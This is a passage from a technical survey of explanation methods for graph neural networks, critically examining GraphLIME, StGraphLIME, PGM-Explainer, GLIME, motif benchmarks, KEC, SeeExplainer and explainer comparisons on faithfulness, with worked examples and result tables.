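Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives $r_1 = 1$, $r_2 = 1/3$ and $s_{12} = 1/3$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the best coefficients are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0$. Raising $\beta_2$ from 0 would increase the loss at a rate of $-1/3 + 0.9/3 + 0.1 = 0.067$, so "cell" keeps a coefficient of 0. If "protein" were not among the features, "cell" would get a coefficient of $1/3 - 0.1 = 0.233$.

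### What a GraphLIME explanation can be faithful to

GraphLIME finds features that vary with the predictions across a neighbourhood, without changing the input of the node it explains. A feature can vary with the predictions even if the model doesn't use it. For example, if "cell" occurred in exactly the same papers as "protein", the two words would have identical matrices, and any split of the 0.9 weight between them would be optimal. Masking one word at a time could show which of them the model uses.

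A prediction also depends on more than the node's own features. Suppose a model labels a paper as biology whenever it cites a paper containing "protein", and ignores the paper's own words. GraphLIME still pairs each prediction with the paper's own words. If papers that cite work on proteins tend to contain "cell", GraphLIME may select "cell" as the explanation, even though the model never uses it.

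Several other limits follow from the formula:

- The coefficients have no direction. Swapping the 0s and 1s for "protein" leaves its matrix unchanged, so a coefficient of 0.9 could mean that the word's presence goes with biology or that its absence does.
- A word that occurs in every paper of the neighbourhood has a centred matrix of zeros. GraphLIME can't select it, even if the prediction depends on it entirely.
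- Small neighbourhoods can't separate many features. There are only seven ways to divide four papers into two groups, so Cora's 1,433 words would have at most seven different nonzero matrices.
- With two classes, nodes that share the same $N$-hop neighbourhood get the same explanation, even if the model predicts different classes for them.

Judging from the formula, nearly equal predictions also cause a problem, though Huang and colleagues report no test of this case. If the model gives every node exactly the same prediction, the centred output matrix is zero and dividing by its norm is undefined. If the predictions differ slightly, the division scales the difference up. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98 give the same $\bar L$ and the same coefficients as 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Without the division, the matrix would be close to zero and the penalty would remove every feature, so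 the user could at least see that there was little to explain.

Yamada and colleagues also assume independent samples, but nodes in one neighbourhood are dependent because their computation graphs overlap and one influential node can shift many of the predictions.

Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Probing GNN Explainers* that GraphLIME's unfaithfulness is at most a constant times $\|(1-r_v)\circ x_v\|_2$. Here $r_v$ is the explanation, a mask of 0s and 1s over node $v$'s features $x_v$, so the norm is the size of the features left out. The proof doesn't depend on how GraphLIME selects features, and the same argument covers a random feature mask, so the bound is weak support for GraphLIME in particular.

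GraphLIME's explanations do not include edges, although edges determine which nodes it compares and affect the predictions for those nodes. Huang and colleagues mention a variant that multiplies the similarity matrices entry by entry with the adjacency matrix, so that only linked pairs of nodes count, but they did not use it in their experiments.

### The original experiments

Huang and colleagues tested GraphLIME on Cora and PubMed, using GraphSAGE and GAT models and simulated users. In the first experiment, they added 10 random noise features to every node, trained models to over 80% test accuracy and explained 200 test predictions. GraphLIME and GNNExplainer rarely selected any noise features, while LIME typically selected between one and four. Avoiding noise is a reasonable minimum requirement, but an explainer can meet it and still select the wrong real features. An overfitted model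 may also use some of the noise, and a faithful explanation would then include it.

Next, they declared a random 30% of the features untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features from the input changed it. The simulated user had to judge from the explanation alone whether each prediction was trustworthy. The table gives the F1 score, in percent, for identifying trustworthy predictions from explanations with 10 features. "Greedy" removes the most influential features until the prediction changes.

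| Explainer | Cora, GraphSAGE | Cora, GAT | PubMed, GraphSAGE | PubMed, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 95.3 | 96.1 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| LIME | 89.3 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 79.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 77.6 | 73.7 | 79.5 | 70.8 |
| Greedy | 71.7 | 72.9 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Random | 40.4 | 37.1 | 21.9 | 36.2 |

This test is closer to faithfulness, because the correct answer depends on how the model responds to a change in its input, but the simulated users applied different rules to different explainers. For GraphLIME and LIME, they rejected a prediction only if removing the untrustworthy features in the explanation changed the output of an approximate linear model. For the other three, they rejected it if the explanation contained any untrustworthy feature. Ten features chosen at random would avoid the untrustworthy 30% only about 3% of the time ($0.7^{10}$), so users following this second rule reject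 nearly every prediction unless the explainer is very selective. The test is therefore informative about how GraphLIME compares with LIME, but not with GNNExplainer.

In the last experiment, the users saw explanations of two models whose test accuracies differed by more than 5 percentage points, and picked the model whose explanations contained fewer noise features. GraphLIME led them to the more accurate model more often than LIME or GNNExplainer, which did only slightly better than chance.

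I did not find these results repeated under the same design, but Agarwal and colleagues later evaluated GraphLIME independently. It was the most faithful of nine methods on a large citation graph, but random edges did better than GraphLIME on a graph of credit customers.

### Surrogates that perturb the graph

Toyokuni and Yamada (2023), in *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC*, extend GraphLIME to nodes, edges and subgraphs. Their method, StGraphLIME, runs the GNN on about 200 altered copies of the input, made by removing random nodes or edges or by adding noise to features. These copies are now the samples in HSIC Lasso, and each node has a matrix that records which pairs of copies both include or both omit it.

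Because the method controls which nodes are removed, an association between a node and the output reflects an effect on the model. The method can also detect redundancy. In the capped model, suppose the four combinations of keeping or removing each red neighbour are equally common among the copies. Each neighbour then has $r = 1/3$, and $s = 0$ between them. With $\rho = 0.1$, both get a coefficient of 0.233, whereas deleting one neighbour at a time gives both 0.

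StGraphLIME has three versions. The basic version penalises each node's coefficient $\alpha_v$ separately. A group version selects whole sets of nodes, defined by random walks or by prior knowledge such as a molecule's functional groups. A fused version adds the penalty $\mu\sum_{(u,v)\in E}|\alpha_u - \alpha_v|$, which pushes linked nodes towards equal coefficients.

Toyokuni and Yamada tested it on GIN models that classified simple synthetic graphs perfectly. A wheel, for example, is a cycle plus a hub linked to every other node. The table shows the share of graphs in which each explainer ranked the expected nodes or edge near the top.

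| Explainer | One hub, top 1 | Both of two hubs, top 2 | Both of two hubs, top 6 | Bridge edge, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StGraphLIME, basic | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| StGraphLIME, group | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| StGraphLIME, fused | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| SubgraphX | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| PGExplainer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

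SubgraphX never ranked both hubs in its top two because it returns connected subgraphs and the hubs are not linked. GNNExplainer's low score for a single hub may partly reflect the conversion from edges to nodes, which gave each node the score of its best edge. If that edge is a spoke of the wheel, the hub ties with the node at the other end. StGraphLIME also had an advantage in tuning, because Toyokuni and Yamada set its penalties using graphs whose hubs they knew, which a user explaining a real model does not have. The chosen values ranged from $10^{-8}$ to 1 across the synthetic tasks.

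On MUTAG, StGraphLIME beat GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, but SubgraphX did best, as measured by the drop in the prediction after altering the selected nodes. The number of copies limits what StGraphLIME can detect. If any set of nodes might be decisive, ruling out errors takes on the order of $2^n$ copies for a graph with $n$ nodes, or about 34 million for a molecule with 25 atoms. Removing nodes can also produce graphs unlike the training data, so the MUTAG experiment added noise to features instead.

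*PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) instead uses a Bayesian network as the surrogate, which represents how variables depend on one another through conditional probabilities. The method replaces the features of randomly chosen nodes with the average over all nodes, runs the GNN, and repeats this 400 to 4,000 times. It then uses statistical tests to discard nodes that appear unrelated to the target prediction, and searches for a Bayesian network that fits the remaining data well. In one example, the Bayesian network gives a node a 47.2% probability of its predicted class, which rises to 65.8% once the state of a particular neighbour is known. A linear surrogate can't represent that one node matters only when another is in a certain state.

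Vu and Thai prove that their selection keeps every variable needed to predict the target, provided that some Bayesian network represents exactly the independences in the data. This condition can fail, for example when the prediction changes only if exactly one of two nodes has altered features, and the method alters each node half the time. Each node on its own is then unrelated to whether the prediction changes, so the tests discard both.

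In node classification, the method may also select a node that has no influence on the target's prediction. The variable for each node records both whether the method altered the node's features and whether the model's prediction for that node changed. If altering node $c$ changes the predictions for both the target and another node $u$, $u$ will appear related to the target. The search can remove the direct link between $u$ and the target, but only if it has enough samples to identify $c$ as the common cause.

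The evidence for PGM-Explainer is mostly about plausibility. On a synthetic dataset designed so that a node's class depends jointly on several other nodes, it matched the planted pattern with an accuracy of 0.953, compared with 0.612 for GNNExplainer. On Bitcoin-Alpha, a network in which traders rate one another, 87% of the accounts in its three-account explanations counted as correct, compared with 38% for GNNExplainer. But Vu and Thai counted an account as wrong if it had rated the target negatively, even though a negative rating can be good evidence that a trader is untrustworthy.

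Jena, Shivottam and Mishra (2025), in *QGraphLIME*, adapt StGraphLIME to quantum GNNs, whose output comes from repeated random measurements and so varies between runs on the same graph. They fit many surrogates, each on freshly altered copies, and report how often each node ranks near the top and how much its score varies. To estimate the distribution of a surrogate statistic to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, they need

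$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

independent surrogates, which is 185 for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. This guarantees that the spread of the scores is well estimated, but a surrogate can be consistently wrong.

The tests used synthetic graphs with at most 16 nodes. In graphs with two hubs, QGraphLIME ranked both hubs in its top two 90% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for StGraphLIME. In graphs with one hub, QGraphLIME always ranked the hub first. Although these were the expected nodes, the model's predictions hardly depended on them. For the basic version, agreement with the model's original prediction was 0.96 after the top-ranked nodes were removed and 0.84 when only those nodes remained.

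### What GLIME corrects in LIME

Methods that alter inputs at random can also give a different explanation on each run. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME, and the GLIME method of Tan and colleagues addresses it for images. With LIME's default width for images, $\sigma = 0.25$, a copy of the image with one region switched off has a weight of $e^{-16}$, or about $10^{-7}$. With 20 regions, a typical copy has half of them off and a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and only about two copies in 100,000 have at most one off. The loss then barely depends on the model's predictions, so the penalty on large coefficients pushes the coefficients towards 0.

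One version, GLIME-Binomial, builds LIME's weights into the sampling. It keeps each region independently with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and weights all copies equally. It converges to the same explanation as LIME but needs far fewer samples. GLIME-Gauss instead adds small random noise to the original input, so its samples stay close to that input and do not depend on what replaces a missing region.

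Tan and colleagues compared the methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. LIME's 20 top-ranked regions had an average Jaccard index of about 0.4 across random seeds, even with more than 2,000 samples, while both GLIME versions were stable with 200 to 400 samples. GLIME's linear model also fit better, and LIME's explained almost none of the variation at small kernel widths. Ten participants rated how well the explanations matched their own understanding of correct predictions, giving GLIME 3.37 out of 5 and LIME 2.96.

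The stability of GLIME-Binomial at the default width is weak evidence in its favor. Under its sampling formula, only about two in a million copies of an image with 20 regions would differ from the original. A few hundred samples would then almost always all be identical to the original, so the method would give the same explanation every time. The results for GLIME-Gauss are better evidence, because its samples do vary.

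Tan and colleagues did not test GLIME on graphs. Its correction would not apply to GraphLIME, because GraphLIME draws no random samples and gives every node in the neighbourhood equal weight.

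## When explanations recover the subgraph the model uses

Several of the experiments above, including Toyokuni and Yamada's tests on wheels, scored explainers on whether they found a planted motif, a pattern that determines the label. Tortorella (2025) describes comparing explanations with annotated answers as the typical way to evaluate graph explainers. This comparison measures plausibility, and it measures faithfulness only if the trained model relies on the motif.

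### The standard benchmarks

The table describes five common motif datasets. "BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a type of random graph in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many edges.

| Dataset | Base graph | Motif | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | BA graph with 300 nodes | 80 five-node houses | Whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside |
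| BA-Community | Two BA graphs, with node features | Houses | The same, for each of the two graphs |
| Tree-Cycles | Eight-level binary tree | 80 six-node cycles | Whether a node is on a cycle |
| Tree-Grid | Eight-level binary tree | 80 three-by-three grids | Whether a node is on a grid |
| BA-2Motifs | Many small BA graphs | One house or one five-node cycle | Which motif the graph contains |

In *Perturb More, Trap More*, Ji, Wang and Wu (2020) measured motif accuracy and fidelity on the first four. For each prediction, they kept as many top-ranked nodes as the motif contains. Accuracy is the percentage of these nodes that belong to the motif. The change in prediction is absolute Fid-, so lower is better.

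| Dataset | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: Grad | Accuracy: GNNExplainer | Change: Grad | Change: GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 1.9 | 81.4 | 81.7 | 0.042 | 0.030 |
| BA-Community | 1.6 | 66.4 | 68.6 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Tree-Cycles | 47.7 | 71.7 | 71.8 | 0.275 | 0.406 |
| Tree-Grid | 74.6 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 0.718 | 0.069 |

GNNExplainer was more accurate than Grad on every dataset, but on Tree-Cycles, where the two were practically tied on accuracy, it preserved the prediction less well. Two explainers can therefore match the motif about equally well and still differ a lot in fidelity. On Tree-Grid, GNNExplainer and Grad differed by 6 points in accuracy and tenfold in how much the prediction changed.

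Ji and colleagues' own explainer, TraP2, had the best scores on both measures on all four datasets, although it beat Grad's fidelity on Tree-Cycles by only 0.003. TraP2 is a surrogate method that runs the GNN on 1,500 copies of the neighbourhood with randomly altered edges and features, then fits a simple model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the least altered copies.

### Why a motif score can mislead

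Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer argue in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that such scores are unfair to explainers when the model doesn't use the planted motif. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises three ways in which the comparison can fail, and Agarwal and colleagues describe a fourth:

- The model may have a default answer. On BA-2Motifs, it could predict "cycle" unless it detects a house. Deleting the cycle would then leave the prediction unchanged, so an explainer that highlights the cycle gets full marks for an unfaithful explanation.
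- The evidence may be redundant. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge, so the part of the house around that edge may be all the model needs. A faithful explainer would highlight only that part and lose marks for the rest. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a related case, in which several explanations are valid but the benchmark accepts only one.
- A trivial method may succeed. Selecting the nearest neighbours can recover a motif without consulting the model at all. On Tree-Grid, random nodes matched the motif better than Grad did, which Ji and colleagues put down to the small neighbourhoods.
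- The model may be weak. If it has not learned the task, it may base its predictions on something other than the motif.

Agarwal and colleagues deal with multiple valid explanations by comparing the explainer's output with each of them and keeping the highest Jaccard index. This helps only if those explanations include the evidence the model uses.

Faber and colleagues also proposed three tasks intended to avoid these problems: the negative-evidence and Infection tasks that He and Mishne reused, and a community-detection task. On Infection, the natural correct explanation is the shortest path from an infected node, provided that path is unique. According to Amara and colleagues, the study tested saliency (Grad), occlusion, IG, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer. No method mastered all three tasks, and PGM-Explainer did poorly.

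Even on a well-designed task, a good average score is weak evidence that any one explanation is good. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) picked the most plausible explainer for each of several models on Infection and plotted its explanation of a random node. The average plausibility was fairly high, but the plotted masks were hard to match with the path from the infected node.

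*B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) uses real molecules whose labels have known rationales instead of synthetic graphs, and it also found limitations in existing explainers. Real molecules make the test more realistic, but a trained model can still predict the labels without using the known rationale. Matuszek and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the model's weights by hand, but this means they test explainers only on models that were not trained.

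### The right edges in a half-trained model

If motif scores measured faithfulness, they would be low for a model that has not yet learned the task. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) tested this by explaining copies of a GNN saved at different points in its training on BA-Shapes. For gradient methods, the AUROC for finding the edges of the house motif rose with the model's accuracy. For PGExplainer and a soft-mask version of GNNExplainer, it was already high early in training.

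These two explainers apparently found the "right" edges in a model that could not yet classify the nodes. Their explanations may depend more on the shape of the graph than on the learned weights. Or an early model may already respond to the edges of a house before it can tell the top from the bottom, in which case the explanations could be faithful. Deleting the highlighted edges from the graph given to the early copies of the model would distinguish these two possibilities.

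Wang and colleagues also found that the motif score of the same gradients ranged from 0.5 to 1.0 depending on how the gradients were processed. Earlier work had passed the absolute gradients through a sigmoid function before computing AUROC. A sigmoid preserves order in exact arithmetic, but some gradients were as small as $10^{-8}$, and numerical error destroyed their order. The score then depended on the sigmoid's temperature and on the threshold for setting tiny gradients to zero. Published gaps between the scores of gradients and GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes may therefore partly reflect this processing.

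### Larger explanations

Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset generator, ShapeGGen, partly in response to the problems that Faber and colleagues raised. It starts with 1,200 copies of a motif and grows each into a subgraph of about 11 nodes by attaching new nodes, mostly to nodes that already have many edges. It then links the subgraphs so that every node has one or two motifs within one hop, and that number is the node's class. Each node also gets 11 features, four correlated with its class and seven random. The generator records which nodes, edges and features make up the correct explanation.

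ShapeGGen controls the data but not what a model learns from them. Since four features correlate with the class, a GNN can get some predictions right without counting motifs. The explanation recorded as correct also includes every motif within the model's range, which was three hops in these experiments. Only motifs within one hop affect the label, so a model could be perfectly accurate without using much of that explanation.

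Agarwal and colleagues used the generator to compare eight explainers on small and large motifs. They measured unfaithfulness with their GEF score, on which 0 is best and 1 is worst. Scores were 59.98% lower when the motif was a triangle than when it was a house. The average score for houses was 0.7476, and Grad's score was 9.33% lower than the other methods'.

They conclude that existing explainers fail on large explanations, but the test may have favoured triangles. It kept the top 25% of each explanation. A triangle makes up 3 of about 12 nodes in its subgraph, or 25%, while a house makes up 5 of about 11, or 45%. The top 25% can therefore hold most of the triangle nodes but only about half of the house nodes, so even a perfect ranking could score worse on houses. The informative features were also slightly stronger in the house dataset, which may have changed how much the models relied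 on motifs. Repeating the comparison with identical features and with explanations as large as the motifs would show how much of the gap comes from the explainers.

### Edges that matter only together

Larger motifs also give edges more opportunity to act jointly. Suppose a two-layer model receives a signal from a red node two hops away, so the signal arrives only if both edges on the path are present. A third, unrelated edge contributes 0.6 by itself:

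$$z = \omega_1\omega_2 + 0.6\,\omega_3$$

On the full graph, $z = 1.6$. The table shows what remains when a user keeps the one or two highest-scoring edges.

| Method | Scores of edges 1, 2 and 3 | $z$ with top edge only | $z$ with top two edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion or edge gradient | 1, 1, 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| IG from an empty graph | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Best possible choice | – | 0.6 | 1 |

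Occlusion gives edges 1 and 2 the full effect of the path, because removing either one breaks it. A user who keeps only the top edge then gets half the path, which has no effect by itself. IG splits the effect between the two edges, so a user who keeps the top two edges gets edge 3 and half the path. No ranking of single edges avoids both errors, because the best single edge, edge 3, is not in the best pair, edges 1 and 2.

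Wang and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. With the edges fixed, a GCN with ReLUs is linear in the node features over any region where no ReLU switches on or off, so one score per feature can describe small changes exactly. With the features fixed and two or more layers, the output contains products of edge weights such as $\omega_1\omega_2$, and one score per edge can't capture them. (Their proof treats a one-layer GCN as linear in its edges, which holds only if node degrees stay fixed.)

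To measure what an explanation misses, they ask how well it predicts the effect of random changes to the input. Let $F$ be the model's output, $X$ the features and $A$ the matrix of edge weights. An explanation supplies a function $p$, and its unfaithfulness is

$$\Delta(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon_X,\epsilon_A}\Big[\big(\underbrace{p(X,A) - p(X-\epsilon_X, A-\epsilon_A)}_{\text{predicted change}} - \underbrace{(F(X,A) - F(X-\epsilon_X, A-\epsilon_A))}_{\text{actual change}}\big)^2\Big]$$

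where $\epsilon_X$ and $\epsilon_A$ are random changes from a distribution that the tester chooses. For a list of scores, $p$ is the weighted sum of the inputs, with the scores as weights. For a subgraph, $p$ is the GNN itself, run on that subgraph.

For the two-edge path alone, $z = \omega_1\omega_2$, both edge gradients are 1. If each edge is removed with probability 0.5, these gradients predict the change correctly unless both edges are removed. In that case they predict a drop of 2 while the actual drop is 1, so $\Delta = 0.25$. The best possible pair of scores, two-thirds each, reduces $\Delta$ to 0.083, and reducing it to 0 requires a function that includes the product $\omega_1\omega_2$.

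### KEC

Wang and colleagues' explainer, KEC, builds such products into $p$. Entry $(v,u)$ of the matrix power $A^k$ adds up the products of edge weights along all $k$-step routes between $u$ and $v$, so in the example $A^2$ contains $\omega_1\omega_2$. For a GNN with $M$ layers, KEC uses

$$p(X,A) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} e_v^\top N(A^k)\, X\, w_k$$

Here $e_v$ selects the node to explain, $N$ normalises by degree, and each $w_k$ contains one weight per feature. Given a sample of random changes, the weights that minimise $\Delta(p)$ have a closed-form solution, much as in ordinary linear regression. The number of unknowns is only $M$ times the number of features, regardless of how many edges the neighbourhood has.

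The table gives $\Delta$ for GCNs. "Weights changed" means changing each edge weight by a random amount of up to 0.5, and "edges removed" means removing each edge with probability 0.5. The linear scores come from fitting one weight per edge to 200 samples.

| Explanation | Cora, weights changed | Cora, edges removed | BA-Shapes, edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, hard mask | 3.81 | 0.53 | 1.29 |
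| GNNExplainer, soft mask | 0.09 | 0.11 | 1.35 |
| PGExplainer | 1.35 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Edge gradient | 0.0007 | 0.38 | 1.57 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.21 | 0.74 | 6.49 |
| Fitted linear scores | 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| KEC | 0.0004 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

Even under this one measure, the ranking of explainers depends on the perturbation. On Cora, edge gradients were nearly as good as KEC when edge weights changed a little, but much worse when whole edges were removed. When Wang and colleagues made large changes to Cora's features and edges together, the gradient beat KEC (0.26 to 0.42, lower is better). They attribute this to having too few samples for 1,433 features. On BA-Shapes, the fitted linear scores beat KEC, and PGExplainer beat the gradient.

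KEC has an advantage because it minimises the same measure that is used to score it. The measure also evaluates $p$ with its products included, while the user gets the gradient of $p$, with one score per edge. For the two-edge path, those scores are 1 and 1, the same as the ordinary edge gradient.

The measure also penalises small explanations. In the model with two red edges, a blue one and a gray one, GNNExplainer's ideal mask keeps the red edges. If each edge is removed with probability 0.5, this mask has an unfaithfulness of 0.5 on the logit, because it doesn't account for the effect of losing the blue edge. Edge gradients score a perfect 0. The gradients are better for a user who wants to know how the model behaves on nearby graphs, but leaving out the blue edge is not a flaw for a user who wants a short sufficient explanation.

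### Scoring groups of edges

Another way to handle joint effects is to score groups of edges instead of single edges. SeeExplainer, from *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (July 2026), does this for graph classification. For a graph with $n$ nodes, it picks the $\sqrt n$ nodes with the most edges as centres and groups every other node around one of them. It splits a group in two whenever the halves' edge-to-node ratios add up to more than the whole group's ratio. It then deletes each group, and each edge between groups, and records how far the output falls. The explanation consists of the groups and between-group edges whose deletion lowers the output more than deleting an average single edge does.

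The nitro group is the motivating example of synergy, but whether its two edges contribute more together than separately depends on how one measures a contribution. If the model responds only when both edges are present, deleting either one has the same effect as deleting both, so the separate contributions add up to more than the joint one. For redundant edges, such as the two red ones in the capped model, deleting both has a larger effect than the two separate deletions combined. Deleting groups therefore mainly helps to find redundant edges, and only if they fall in the same group. The grouping depends on the shape of the graph, not on the model.

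SeeExplainer had the highest fidelity, defined as Fid+ minus Fid-, on all ten datasets for both GIN and GCN. For the GIN on Mutagenicity, it scored 78.6, compared with 55.6 for EiG-Search and 5.5 for GNNExplainer. These scores are averages over five sparsity levels, from 0.5 to 0.9. But SeeExplainer has no setting for explanation size, and its fidelity was the same at all five levels to within rounding error, so the comparison did not hold explanation size equal. Part of SeeExplainer's lead may come from larger explanations, which tend to score better.

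An ablation gives some evidence of joint effects in the models. For the GIN on MUTAG, the full explanation scored 64.2, while the groups alone scored 16.1 and the edges between groups alone scored 11.5. However, splitting any large explanation in two could also produce such a drop.

### Retraining on the explanation

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a test of whether explanations find the structure that causes the label. The idea is that causes keep their predictive power when other properties of the data change, so a model that focuses on them should generalise better. Their Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) works as follows:

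1. Train a GNN on graphs from one part of the data, such as the lightest quarter of the molecules, and explain its predictions.
2. Find the connected pattern that occurs most often in the explanations, and mark every node that belongs to a copy of it.
3. Train a new GNN on the same graphs, with a penalty on its gradients at all unmarked nodes.
4. Test the new GNN on graphs from another part of the data, such as the heaviest quarter. EGS is the percentage change in accuracy relative to a GNN trained without the penalty.

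EGS does not test faithfulness and is closer to a motif test that can be run without knowing the motif. If the original model relies on a shortcut that stops working for heavier molecules, a faithful explanation will mark the shortcut, and the retrained model will generalise badly. An unfaithful explanation that happens to mark the true cause will get a high score.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models on two synthetic and two molecular datasets, using four backbones and eight explainers. As a check, they also tested masks of the nodes that ShapeGGen or chemists had identified as the cause of the label. With GAT, these correct masks improved generalisation on every split in the main results, by 0.01% to 10.58%, and did better than any explainer's masks on the two datasets compared. The benefit was less reliable with other backbones. On one molecular dataset, correct masks made GIN generalise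 worse on two of the four splits.

On the synthetic dataset with triangles, many explainers scored exactly 0 because step 2 often reduced their explanations to a path of three nodes. Such a path occurs almost everywhere, so every node ended up marked and the penalty had no effect. A score of 0 on this dataset is therefore weak evidence about the explanation itself.

The reported scores are also probably too high, because for each split Zhang and colleagues report the maximum EGS across the three other splits. Even if an explanation made no difference and the three results varied independently around zero, the maximum would be positive seven times out of eight.

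## What comparisons of explainers found

In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight explainers without assuming that the correct explanation was known. They used five graphs, with one node-level and one edge-level task on each. For each of the ten tasks, they trained two-layer GCNs and GATs and explained 100 predictions. No explainer was best on every measure, though Grad × Input and integrated gradients (IG) came close.

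Their measure of faithfulness, pertinence, compares an explainer's ranking with random ones. For edges, it works as follows:

1. Delete edges in order of their scores until the prediction changes, up to a limit of 100 deletions.
2. Delete the same number of edges in a random order, and repeat this with between 30 and 100 random orders.
3. Count how often the explainer's order has left the model's output strictly lower than the random order has after the same number of deletions.

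For features, the test swaps in values from a typical node that the model assigns to another class. A second measure, effective compactness, is the number of changes needed in step 1.

Nerini and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level for pertinence, but ties count as failures, so the real chance level can be lower. In the small model with two red edges, a blue one and a gray one, deleting one red edge brings the logit to 0. If that counts as a changed prediction, the comparison stops after one deletion. Half of the random orders also start with a red edge and so tie with the best possible ranking, which then scores only 0.5.

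The table gives average pertinence. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the inputs, working backwards layer by layer. GraphMask, by Schlichtkrull and colleagues, replaces messages with a learned vector.

| Explainer | Node classification: features | Node classification: edges | Edge classification: features | Edge classification: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad × Input | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
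| IG | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Grad | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

A method is on the Pareto front for two measures if no other method does at least as well on both and better on one. For pertinence and compactness, only Grad × Input and IG are on the front. For pertinence and running time, LRP and Grad are also on it, but only because they are faster by about a hundredth of a second or less. IG took 0.3 to 1.3 seconds per explanation and Grad × Input took under 0.03, so Nerini and colleagues recommend Grad × Input as the default.

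Grad and Grad × Input should give the same results on edges, because an edge mask has the value 1 everywhere and multiplying by it changes nothing. They probably differ because Grad's scores were absolute values, which is the default in the Captum library. Edges that count against the prediction would then rank high, and deleting them would raise the output. If so, the Grad × Input column better reflects how signed edge gradients perform.

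GNNExplainer ranked features well but edges hardly better than chance. He and Mishne's results suggest that it orders the edges it keeps almost arbitrarily, and pertinence tests that order. This is a more plausible cause of its weaker results than the one Nerini and colleagues propose, random perturbations made without access to the model's internals, because GNNExplainer uses the model's gradients.

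The study also measured stability, the similarity of two explanations of the same prediction. For edges in node classification, GNNExplainer scored 0.96 and the gradient methods scored 1.00. A score of 0.96 does not show that two explanations rank edges similarly, because two masks with weights drawn independently between 0.45 and 0.55 would also score about 0.96, even though their rankings are unrelated. GNNExplainer's score is therefore compatible with the large differences between restarts that Di Mauro and colleagues found.

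The comparison did not include GraphLIME, PGExplainer or SubgraphX. It was limited to explainers that score both features and edges, handle both classification and regression, and have an explicit open-source licence.

### Bounds and random controls

Older comparisons did test GraphLIME. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal and colleagues evaluated seven explainers and two random controls on nine datasets, eight for node classification and one (MUTAG) for graph classification. They used GraphSAGE for the node tasks and a GCN for MUTAG. In each explanation, they kept the top 25% of features or edges and set the rest to zero.

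They define unfaithfulness over a set $\mathcal{K}$ that contains a node $u$ and slightly altered copies of it, and prove an upper bound:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{u'\in\mathcal{K}}\big\|f(G_{u'}) - f(t(E_u, G_{u'}))\big\|_2 \;\le\; \gamma\,\frac{1+|\mathcal{K}|}{|\mathcal{K}|}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

Here $f$ returns the probabilities of all classes, and $t$ applies the explanation $E_u$ as a mask. $\Delta$ is the difference the mask makes to the node's representation, and $\gamma$ limits how much the rest of the network can magnify that difference.

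The proof works backwards from the output. The softmax function can magnify a difference between two sets of logits by at most a fixed factor, and the final layer can magnify a difference in its input by at most the norm of its weight matrix. The activation function has a similar limit. The product of these factors is $\gamma$, and the remaining term in the bound is the change in the input to the first layer. A feature mask causes this change by leaving out features, and an edge mask causes it by removing messages from some neighbours.

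The bound depends on the size of the change, not its direction. In the small model, the logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, so the change in probability is similarly bounded by a quarter of the change in the logit. Keeping both red edges raises the logit from 1 to 2, and keeping only the gray edge lowers it to 0. The bound is 0.25 in both cases, while the actual changes are 0.150 and 0.231. The bound can rule out a large error, but it doesn't distinguish the edges that drive the prediction from an edge that has no effect.

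On the German credit graph, whose nodes are bank customers, no explainer's measured unfaithfulness exceeded its bound. The nine methods' ranking by bound agreed fairly well with their ranking by measured unfaithfulness (a rank correlation of 0.72). This supports the theory, but a user who can compute $\Delta$ can also run the model on the masked input and measure the error directly.

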